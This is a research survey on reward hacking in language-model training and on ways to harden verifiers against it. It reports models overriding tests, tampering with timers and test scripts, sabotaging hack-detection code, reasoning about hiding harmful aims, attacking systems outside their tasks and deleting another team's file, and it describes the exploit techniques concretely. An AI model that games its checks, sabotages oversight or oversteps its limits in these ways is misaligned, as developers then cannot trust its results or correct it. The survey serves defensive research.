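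An exploit rate of 0.8% may be acceptable in an evaluation, but it is high for training. With 512 rollouts per step, as in R1-Zero's training, it would produce about four exploits at every step. If those exploits earned a reward, training could reinforce them from the beginning. Hardening stops only the exploits that designers know about, and Thaman expects it to help less as models find subtler ones.

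### Hacking inherited from training data

A policy can begin reinforcement learning already inclined to hack its reward. Khalifa and colleagues studied this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one with the problem and one with the test, and can rewrite both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate calculation, hidden from the model, checks whether it solved the original problem.

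They first collected worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes altered the test when it could not find a solution. Following common practice, they kept every example that passed, regardless of how it passed. The filter that let wrong patches into SWE-smith had the same flaw. About 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or roughly 190, were hacks.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on the o4-mini examples and ran reinforcement learning again. This time, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the hacked examples and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the change.

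The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always overrode the test, while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to one it could reach.

The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, where the models could see up to three tests per problem. Among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before this training to 38% afterwards. For a Qwen model specialised in code, it rose from 4% to 41%. The models could not override the verifier in this setting, so they wrote programs to fit the visible test values. This suggests that they had learned to look for shortcuts in general. However, a language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

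Khalifa and colleagues also tried reducing the reward for hacked rollouts, which brought hacking below 20% while performance on the real task kept improving. But their penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 still left a hack with more reward than an honest failure. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight hacks for a reward of 0.25 and the other seven fail. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the hack's advantage is +2.65, the same as with a reward of 1. A designer who can detect tampering reliably should therefore give hacked rollouts no reward.

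### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked whether learning to cheat on coding tasks affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. They taught a pretrained Anthropic model about reward hacks, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments they knew were vulnerable to these hacks.

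The model learned to hack, and at about the same time its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to the coding reward. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind an appearance of good behaviour. They also asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious users. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

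The researchers deliberately supplied knowledge of the hacks and chose environments where the hacks worked. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once hacking is established, but reveals little about how often ordinary training leads to it. InternetUA reports that an August 2026 Anthropic study again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

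One remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that taking the shortcut was acceptable. Changing one line of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models associate cheating with other bad behaviour because the two occur together in the text they learned from. When a model has permission to cheat, cheating no longer breaks its instructions, so the model may be less likely to generalise from cheating to breaking other rules.

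This result supports the view that developers should make hacks harmless because they can't prevent them all. The method adds little overhead and may protect against exploits that nobody has discovered, but it doesn't repair the reward. If the policy hacks the reward in nearly every rollout, it gets almost no practice at the intended task, and even an accurate verifier for that task is hardly used.

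Khalifa and colleagues compared the remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. Inoculation nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, but it suppressed honest performance early in training, which only partly recovered. Removing hacked examples beforehand and penalising hacks during training both preserved more of the model's ability. Prompts that forbade tampering also reduced hacking, but the stricter version reduced honest performance to zero. Although these comparisons involve one small model and a simple game, they support fixing known loopholes first and using inoculation as a backstop for the rest, which is how MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend using it.

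### When models fail to learn the hack

Researchers at EleutherAI had trouble producing reward hacking at all. *Investigating reward hacking* describes their set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own vulnerable verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether the program really works. Hints in the problem descriptions made it possible to deduce the exploits. The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but these models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

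The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B showed similar ability, each finding about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

This does not contradict the experiments by Khalifa or MacDiarmid and their colleagues, who supplied examples or descriptions of hacks before most of the hacking appeared. EleutherAI's models had to work out the exploits during training, and the runs may have been too short or the models too weak for that.

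A policy's early failure to hack its evaluator is also poor evidence that it won't do so later in training. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment in which a policy could overwrite its own evaluator. Its attempts failed at first and became less common, but they later succeeded. By the end, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, hacked in 99.9% of cases and solved only 1.2% of the problems on its first attempt.

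### Cheating by current models

In the newest broad comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the AI security company Gray Swan reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test covered 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The table shows eight of the models. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's account.

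| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, which suggests that greater ability does not have to lead to frequent cheating. But Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than tampering with a reward. According to Faisal, it includes crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

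Other tests give higher rates for models from the same companies. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five broke the rules. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. The models searched online for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the evaluation software for answers. In one case, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and ran code that contacted outside internet services and set off a security alert.

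The two sets of results use different models, tasks and definitions, so they do not show that cheating fell between July and November. Both also come from finished models, where a successful cheat is not reinforced as it would be during training.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

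If rollouts share a workspace during training, an exploit that one finds by luck could reach many others within a single step. The policy would then produce the exploit far more often than its original rarity suggests, and the early phase in which it would otherwise spread slowly could almost disappear. Each rollout should therefore start from a fresh copy of the environment, with no access to files or messages left by earlier attempts.

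## Searching for exploits before training

Fresh copies and protected files block the exploits that developers already know about. To find others before the policy does, developers can test the reward with an attacker, a program or model that tries to earn full marks without doing the task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. It measures the reward's resistance only to that attacker, given the number of attempts it had and how much of the verifier it could see.

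### What a failed attack is worth

A report that nobody found an exploit means little unless it specifies the attacker, its budget and what it could access. In Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified, using a stronger attacker more than doubled the measured exploit rate.

Access to the verifier's code can matter just as much. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for fast programs for graphics chips. The score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the submission, so slowing the reference also raises the score. One model that could read the verifier's code submitted a program that found the reference in Python's memory and made it do useless multiplications before every timed run, for a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts on the same task,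 attackers without access to the code never found this trick.

Forty-nine attempts are also too few to reliably find rare exploits. If an exploit turns up once in 1,000 attempts, 49 attempts have a 95% chance of missing it, while a training run as long as R1-Zero's would produce it about 5,300 times.

Some flaws in graders are hard to find by attacking them. Rajan had an agent attack 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders check scientific outputs such as fitted parameters. The agent could not read the tests and had one attempt of up to an hour per task. It failed on all 61. Rajan also took the correct outputs for 40 tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as rescaling numbers or shuffling rows, and ran the graders on the 780 results. Five graders accepted wrong outputs, including four that the agent had attacked without success. One of the five checked only the row count and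 minimum value of each table, so it gave full marks to a table whose other key entries were not numbers.

Developers can also test the attacker on exploits they have planted themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), built to measure how often models cheat, plants known exploits in its tasks and detects their use automatically, so no judge has to read the transcripts. The same design would show how many planted exploits an attacker misses. If the attacker misses most of them, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

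### Fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to verifiers for arithmetic answers, short Python functions and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). For each kind of task, Ray wrote a buggy checker with mistakes that programmers plausibly make, and a strict checker without them. A generator then altered answers in known ways, and both checkers judged every result. Any answer that the buggy checker accepted and the strict one rejected was a candidate exploit.

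Suppose the correct answer is 42 and a response reads "It looks like 42 at first. Final answer: 41." A checker that takes the first number in the text accepts this response, while one that reads only the marked final answer rejects it.

The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray then added the missing checks one at a time. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. Checking for contradictory answers had no effect, and a tighter numerical tolerance eliminated the remaining false positives. For code, the rate fell from 55% to 26% when the checker stopped accepting printed text in place of a returned value, and to zero when it ran hidden tests.

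Simple search over a fixed pool of answer templates was enough to exploit the bugs. It found an exploit of the arithmetic checker within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all of them. Ray also trained a minimal policy with one adjustable number per template. It earned an average reward of 0.97 from the buggy arithmetic checker, although the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers.

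Because Ray planted the bugs and chose the templates, these speeds are a poor guide to how quickly a language model would exploit a real verifier. Ray's tests of existing software are more informative. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's rules counted as wrong. Those 10 contained the right value but didn't mark a final answer, and some designers would accept them. A widely used validator for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. A fuzzing result should therefore include the share of inputs that the verifier could parse. Comparing two checkers also misses any error that they share.

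### The hacker-fixer loop

A language model can look for kinds of wrong answer that nobody thought to include in fuzzing. Zhong and colleagues had three leading models attack 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that type commands in a terminal. The models could not see the verifiers' code, but they passed 323 tasks (16%) without solving them. A model judge separated the hacks from legitimate solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked 49 of the hackable tasks by hand.

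The number of hackable tasks depends on how researchers count them as well as on the attackers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) later reported 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 from the same number of successful hacks, 3,632. The difference probably comes from how the researchers matched attempts to tasks and removed duplicates.

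Many tasks had several independent flaws. One asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process with the right name, or by replacing the command that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Blocking one of these hacks leaves the other two, so Zhong and colleagues repeat the search after every repair:

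1. **Attack.** A model called the hacker tries up to three times to earn full reward without solving the task.
2. **Patch.** A second model, the fixer, studies the successful attack and edits the verifier to block it.
3. **Validate.** A third model, the solver, attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after 10 rounds.

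On KernelBench, Gemini 3 Flash was both the hacker and the fixer. The 100 tasks share one verifier, which compares a program's output with the reference and times it. One known exploit replaces Python's clock with a function that always returns zero, so the program seems infinitely fast. To test the hardened verifier, the researchers collected 15 exploits from public reports and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry out each one about nine times. Hardening the verifier reduced its success rate from 62% to 0%. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%.

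The loop was less effective on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where the tasks and their flaws are more varied. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at exploiting the tasks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but its success with eight exploits devised by people fell only from 50% to 39%. The most successful of these exploits leaves a background process running until the test script appears, then replaces it with a script that records a pass. It worked in 87% of attempts before hardening and 73% after.

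Some tasks cannot be fixed by changing the verifier. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container, the result looks the same as if the agent had deleted the file without overwriting it.

### Why the loop needs an honest solver

A verifier that rejects every submission can't be exploited, and the KernelBench loop nearly produced one. To save time, Zhong and colleagues validated patches in this loop with the reference solution instead of a solver model. Along with the exploits, the fixer blocked "load_inline", the standard function for submitting custom GPU code, which the task instructions demonstrate. The reference solution never calls this function, so it still passed and the loop kept the patch. The final verifier rejected every honest submission from both test models.

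The 0% attack rates above come from a version with one further repair, in which the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that the verifier had rejected and asked it to relax the verifier. This version accepted 98% of honest submissions from Gemini and 92% from Opus, and still stopped every attack in the test.

By contrast, relaxing the fifth-round verifier in the same way raised the share of known exploits it let through from 5% to 41%. The relaxed version also let through 61% of the attacks Gemini made without hints. The strict version had passed no honest submissions, so much of its apparent strength came from rejecting nearly everything. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate for honest work.

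A solver model reduces this problem but does not remove it. The Terminal-Bench loop used one, and honest success still fell from 76% to 65%. For example, in a logistic regression debugging task, the fixer compared the program's gradients with a reference. This blocked faked results but also rejected honest solutions that added regularisation, a standard technique that changes the gradients.

### What code access and shared repairs add

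During hardening, Zhong and colleagues let the hacker read the verifier's code, which the attackers in the final test could not see. They also let fixers share general repairs between tasks. The table shows how often attacks on the KernelBench verifier succeeded with and without these two additions.

| Hardening method | Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No hints, Claude Opus 4.7 |
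|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 76% | 61% |
| Hacker cannot read code, no sharing | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Hacker cannot read code, shared repairs | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Hacker reads code, no sharing | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Hacker reads code, shared repairs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The loop with neither addition stopped after two rounds because its hacker could find no more exploits. The verifier was robust by the loop's own standard, but about half of the known exploits still worked, and Opus 4.7 succeeded as often as it had before hardening.

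Sharing repairs helps because the KernelBench tasks have the same verifier. The final verifier for the task that the researchers tested contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. On Terminal-Bench, sharing repairs without code access raised the success rate of known exploits (excluding honest solutions) from 43% to 51%, perhaps because the repairs added scripts that the exploits could hijack.

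### Separating the verifier from the workspace

Zeng and colleagues moved grading out of the agent's container before they started the loop, so that the agent could not affect the tests by leaving behind a rigged copy of Python or another tool they use. They ran each task's reference solution in a throwaway container, recorded which files it changed, and used that record to list the expected outputs. For grading, they copied only the listed files from the agent's container into a fresh one.

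The first list was deliberately broad, and the fixer could narrow it or edit the verifier. Each change had to pass three checks. A model reviewed it for weakened tests or altered requirements, every stored honest solution had to pass again, and a new solver had to succeed without seeing the reference or the verifier. In one image-classification task, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but the new solver's program needed a helper file that the fixer had dropped from the list. The loop rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file back to the list.

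The hacker and fixer were both GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the attackers in the final test. The test covered 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that Luna could solve, with three attempts per task in each condition. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| Condition | Original tasks | After separation | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
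| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation accounted for most of the reduction in successful known exploits, which mostly tamper with tools that the tests rely on. It barely affected an attacker who could read the verifier. The loop lowered that attacker's success rate to 76.8% in the first two rounds, which was most of the improvement, and eventually to 63.1%. Hardening cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees.

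Without the three checks on repairs, attacks with the verifier's code succeeded less often, in 57.5% of attempts, but honest success fell to 71.2%. Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task and then making a single repair. With the same checks, this left the attack success rate at 83.3%. This method used about a sixth of the loop's budget, and that difference may explain some of the loop's advantage.

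Results on other benchmarks followed the same pattern. After hardening, Opus 5 never succeeded on 53 KernelBench tasks without the code, but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with it. On 155 automatically generated terminal tasks, the corresponding rates were 35.1% without the code and 74.2% with it.

### Running the repairs

Checking repairs by running them takes time, but it helps because models are unreliable at writing and judging tests. Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block exploits in 11 coding tasks, then ran the tests on the reference solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference solutions failed 65 (61.9%). Some tests imported code from the wrong place, and one asserted the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. If developers had added these tests to the reward, it would have rejected correct patches.

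A model judge also assessed whether each test blocked its exploit. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of the judge's positive verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong. In 14 of the 30 cases, the test failed on the reference. In the other 16, both the reference and the exploit passed, so the test did not block the exploit. Discarding tests that fail on the reference removes only the first kind of error. In the runs that discarded them, 16 of 42 verdicts were still wrong.

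These mistakes can make a repair effort look far more successful than it is. In the run without that filter, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The first version of Rajan's paper reported that 9 of 11 tasks had been repaired. The current version withdraws that figure, which Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey. Eight tasks are too few to estimate how often repairs fail in general, but they show that a judge's approval cannot replace running the tests.

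Rajan now counts a repair only if the reference passes the new test and the exploit fails it. A later search of SWE-smith's training data produced tests that met this rule for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. The programs that run these checks also need checking. One of Rajan's scripts applied only the parts of an exploit patch that fit, then ran the tests anyway. A reference solution also covers only one honest way of doing a task, as the blocked function on KernelBench shows, so a repair should be run on several other honest solutions too.

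### When the policy searches harder than the attacker

The main objection to all these methods is that training may search for exploits more thoroughly than any attacker developers can practically run. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence for this in *Reward Under Attack*. They tested process reward models with three kinds of attack: fixed edits to solutions, a gradient-based search for text that raises the score, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

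The gradient search easily exploited a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, raising the average score of flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 by adding 100 tokens. The search failed against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Yet policies trained on such rewards scored above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The policy trained against the Qwen model learned to write very little, leaving the reward model no wrong steps to penalise. The gradient search could not have found this strategy because it could only insert text into an existing solution.

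The weak-to-strong results partly answer the objection. After Luna hardened the Terminal-Bench tasks, the three stronger models succeeded in only 8% to 12% of attempts when they didn't have the verifier's code. A defender can therefore be weaker than the attacker if it has better information. Opus 5's remaining successes were concentrated in 18 of the 102 tasks, where about two-thirds of its attempts worked. Developers could leave those tasks out of training. The attackers also had instructions to cheat, so their success rates are probably higher than an ordinary policy's would be at the start of training.

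A policy in training learns from its reward after every attempt, which the attackers in these tests could not do. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues collected one set of attacks and scored the same programs against every version of the verifier. They argue that an attacker with no view of the verifier and no feedback would have submitted the same programs to each version. That is reasonable for their attackers, but over thousands of steps a policy can work out what a verifier accepts without reading its code. Its success rate could then rise from the 12.1% that Opus 5 achieved without the code towards the 63.1% that Opus 5 achieved with it.

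The hardening loop can also stop too early. An exploit that works one time in five has about an even chance of escaping three attacks. In one KernelBench task, which asks for a fast way to average a large array, the loop made five repairs and stopped when three further attacks failed. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the calculation to the computer's main processor, where the timer for the graphics chip did not count it. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe "robust" as the outcome on which the loop stops, not as a guarantee of security.

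Zhong and colleagues suggest that the gap will be smaller if the hacker and the policy come from the same model generation, because similar training should lead them to similar exploits. This is plausible early in training, but less so once reinforcement learning has changed what the policy tries.

A direct test would be to train one policy on the original tasks and another on the hardened ones, then compare how much each learns to cheat. Zeng and colleagues leave this to future work. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested any defence against learnable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

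Anthropic's experience with its own training runs suggests that vetting helps but misses some flaws. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of all the company's reinforcement learning environments before and during training. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, and other flawed environments went undetected.

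Two months earlier, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking. For example, the model was adding many disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. A separate grading container would not have stopped this, because the model only had to write text that scored well.

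## Auditing the reward while the policy changes

Tests before training measure a verifier on the outputs of an attacker or an untrained model. The false-positive rate is an average over those outputs, so it can become outdated as training changes what the policy produces, even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong answers that contradict themselves, but only 20% of wrong answers that are consistent. If four-fifths of the policy's wrong answers contradict themselves, the judge rejects 76% of all the wrong answers. If training reverses these proportions, the same judge rejects only 34%.

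### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The researchers used only problems on which every model made at least one mistake, which limits the influence of problem difficulty.

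Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Even GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B in judging solutions by strong models.

If a judge accepts every correct solution, J equals the share of wrong solutions it rejects. A fall in J from 0.68 to 0.17 would then remove three-quarters of the average learning signal. On problems the policy solves 40% of the time, the hacked share would rise from 32% to 55%. But a stronger policy makes fewer mistakes, so if it solved those problems 80% of the time, the hacked share would be only 17%, even at the lower J. This is another reason to measure the hacked share as well as the false-positive rate.

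Zhou and colleagues compared separate models, not one policy at different stages of training, and their judges had no reference answers. Gupta and Joshi therefore consider it only a hypothesis that checkers with reference answers lose accuracy in the same way. They also report that the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. Moving to harder prompts during training can therefore change a verifier's error rates even before the policy changes.

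### When the policy supplies its own answer key

The decline is easiest to see when the reward comes from the policy itself. In majority-vote training, the policy answers a question several times, and each rollout that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1, so no one needs to know the correct answer.

He and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that this reward strengthens whatever answer the policy already prefers. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy under the current reward gives that answer with probability

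p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.4 and β = 1, the probability rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93, whether or not the answer is right. A real training step moves the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it matched a model trained with the true answers, but then its performance on three benchmarks fell while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, the share of rollouts given the correct reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Careful tuning delayed the collapse to around step 1,000 but did not prevent it.

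The reward can become less accurate even if the majority answer never changes. Suppose three of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer and the other five give different wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards three rollouts and correctly rejects five, so 62.5% of its rewards are right. Once the policy converges on the majority answer, the vote wrongly rewards all eight. Correctly rejecting scattered wrong answers can also make the reward look accurate early on. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were.

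A pilot run on a small set of problems may not reveal reward hacking. When He and colleagues trained on 32 or 128 problems, the model remained stable for all 600 steps, but runs with 512 or more problems consistently led to reward hacking. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces this to changes that shift the answers to all problems in the same way, such as a preference for one format or value. Such a change gains reward from every problem at once, while a change specific to one problem gains reward only from that problem. Removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again.

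He and colleagues conclude that external checks are a better basis for long training, because a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves. This is true of the compiler's rules, and a checker that never accepts a wrong answer has a false-positive rate of zero under every policy. But the coverage of a set of unit tests changes with the programs the policy writes.

### What the training record cannot reveal

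Moya and colleagues prove that developers cannot reliably use training logs to find errors the verifier has accepted if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. This holds even when the logs include every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

The proof uses two hypothetical training runs with the same prompts, verifier, starting policy, algorithm and random choices. Every accepted response is correct in one run, while some are wrong in the other.

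1. The policies start out identical, so they give the same response to the first prompt.
2. The verifier gives both responses the same verdict, because the verdict depends only on the prompt and the response.
3. The same verdict leads to the same update, so the policies remain identical.
4. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the complete records are identical.
5. Any alarm computed from the record must therefore go off in both runs or in neither.

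By Proposition 4.1, a detector raises false alarms in the first run as often as it catches errors in the second, and collecting more data from the same verifier does not help.

Proposition 4.2 shows that a monitor may be unable to tell which accepted responses are wrong, even if it knows that some are. Suppose the policy writes two programs, one that treats 1900 as a leap year and one that does not. Both pass the earlier leap-year tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000. The record would be the same if the correct and incorrect programs swapped places, so a monitor that labels them from the record alone must be wrong in one of the two cases. Guessing at random doesn't help, because for any accepted response the probability of a wrong label is at least one half in one of the cases.

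The same swap proves Proposition 4.3, which concerns attempts to correct training. A change that makes the wrong program less likely in one case makes the right program less likely in the other, so no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct responses.

Anyone who knows the calendar can tell which program is right, but the record doesn't contain that knowledge. Moya and colleagues note that knowledge of the task can rule out some possible definitions of correctness, in which case the proof no longer applies. For example, a monitor that recognises a lookup table in a submitted program relies on knowledge of programming. The collapse to responses of under 30 tokens was a warning sign only because people know that mathematical solutions are usually longer.

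The propositions rule out a guarantee that covers every possible definition of correctness, but they do not show that monitors fail on any particular task. The verifier is fixed and accepts every correct response, as in the earlier results. Allowing it to reject correct responses would not make monitoring easier, because this only adds possibilities that a monitor cannot tell apart using the record.

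A KL penalty cannot tell right from wrong either, but it can limit how much accepted errors increase. Let *p₀* be the share of responses the verifier accepts at the start, *E* the probability of an accepted error, and *E₀* that probability under the reference policy. For exact gradient ascent starting from the reference, Moya and colleagues derive

KL ≤ (1 − p₀)/β and |E − E₀| ≤ √(KL/2)

If *p₀* is 0.2, KL must stay below 0.02 to guarantee that *E* rises by no more than 10 percentage points, which requires a β of at least 40. R1-Zero was trained with a β of 0.001. With that value, the bound on KL is 800, which is too high to guarantee any limit on *E*.

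### Using audits to correct the policy

An audit supplies the missing information by checking an accepted rollout against another source of correctness. Moya and colleagues use the results to adjust each training update:

1. Audit some of the accepted rollouts and identify the wrong ones.
2. Estimate the change in the policy's parameters that would make those errors less likely.
3. Remove the part of this change that would affect how fast overall acceptance grows.
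4. Add the rest to the ordinary update.

If *g* is the gradient of the verifier's reward, *d* the gradient of the probability of the audited errors, and λ the strength of the correction, the added term is

u = −λ × (d − (d·g/‖g‖²) × g)

The correction doesn't change how fast the total probability of accepted responses grows, so any probability it takes from wrong accepted responses goes to correct ones. In a simpler experiment without step 3, the correction initially made both correct and wrong accepted responses less likely.

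The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% incorrect responses that the verifier accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected. They then trained the model for 20 rounds.

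| Training | Correct responses on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO with audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| GRPO with audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, so judged by its reward, performance looked nearly perfect. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses worked almost as well as auditing all of them.

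The experiment suited auditing because the errors were common from the start, all came from the same shortcut, and a program could identify them perfectly. Rare errors are harder to correct. To account for unaudited rollouts, the method divides each audited error's contribution by the probability that its rollout was selected for audit. An error therefore counts four times if one in four accepted rollouts is audited, and a thousand times if one in a thousand is. At the lower rate, a single detected error can dominate an update, while most updates receive no correction. Incorrect audit results would weaken the method further.

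### Replacing the verifier on some steps

A simpler approach is to let an oracle compute the reward on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this on their arithmetic task, where a program could supply the true reward. When a flaw had caused learning to plateau, using the oracle on one step in 10 mostly turned the plateau into a delay. When a flaw had caused a collapse, the same schedule only slowed it, and preventing it required the oracle on every second step.

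In most cases, the policy still learned to produce the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every rollout, so only the oracle steps provided a learning signal. These steps save the training run without fixing the verifier. The final model still produces the unwanted trigger, and stopping the oracle steps would leave almost no learning signal.

The number of oracle judgements also grows quickly. These runs had 500 steps with 256 rollouts each, so using the oracle on one step in 10 takes 12,800 judgements, and using it on every second step takes 64,000. For R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, the same schedules would take about 530,000 and 2.7 million. People could not make that many judgements, so the oracle would have to be a program or a more expensive model.

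### How many rollouts to audit

If auditing is too expensive to guide every update, a smaller random sample can still limit how common accepted errors are likely to be. Suppose a share *e* of rewarded rollouts is wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence:

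e ≈ 3/n

| Rewarded rollouts audited, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

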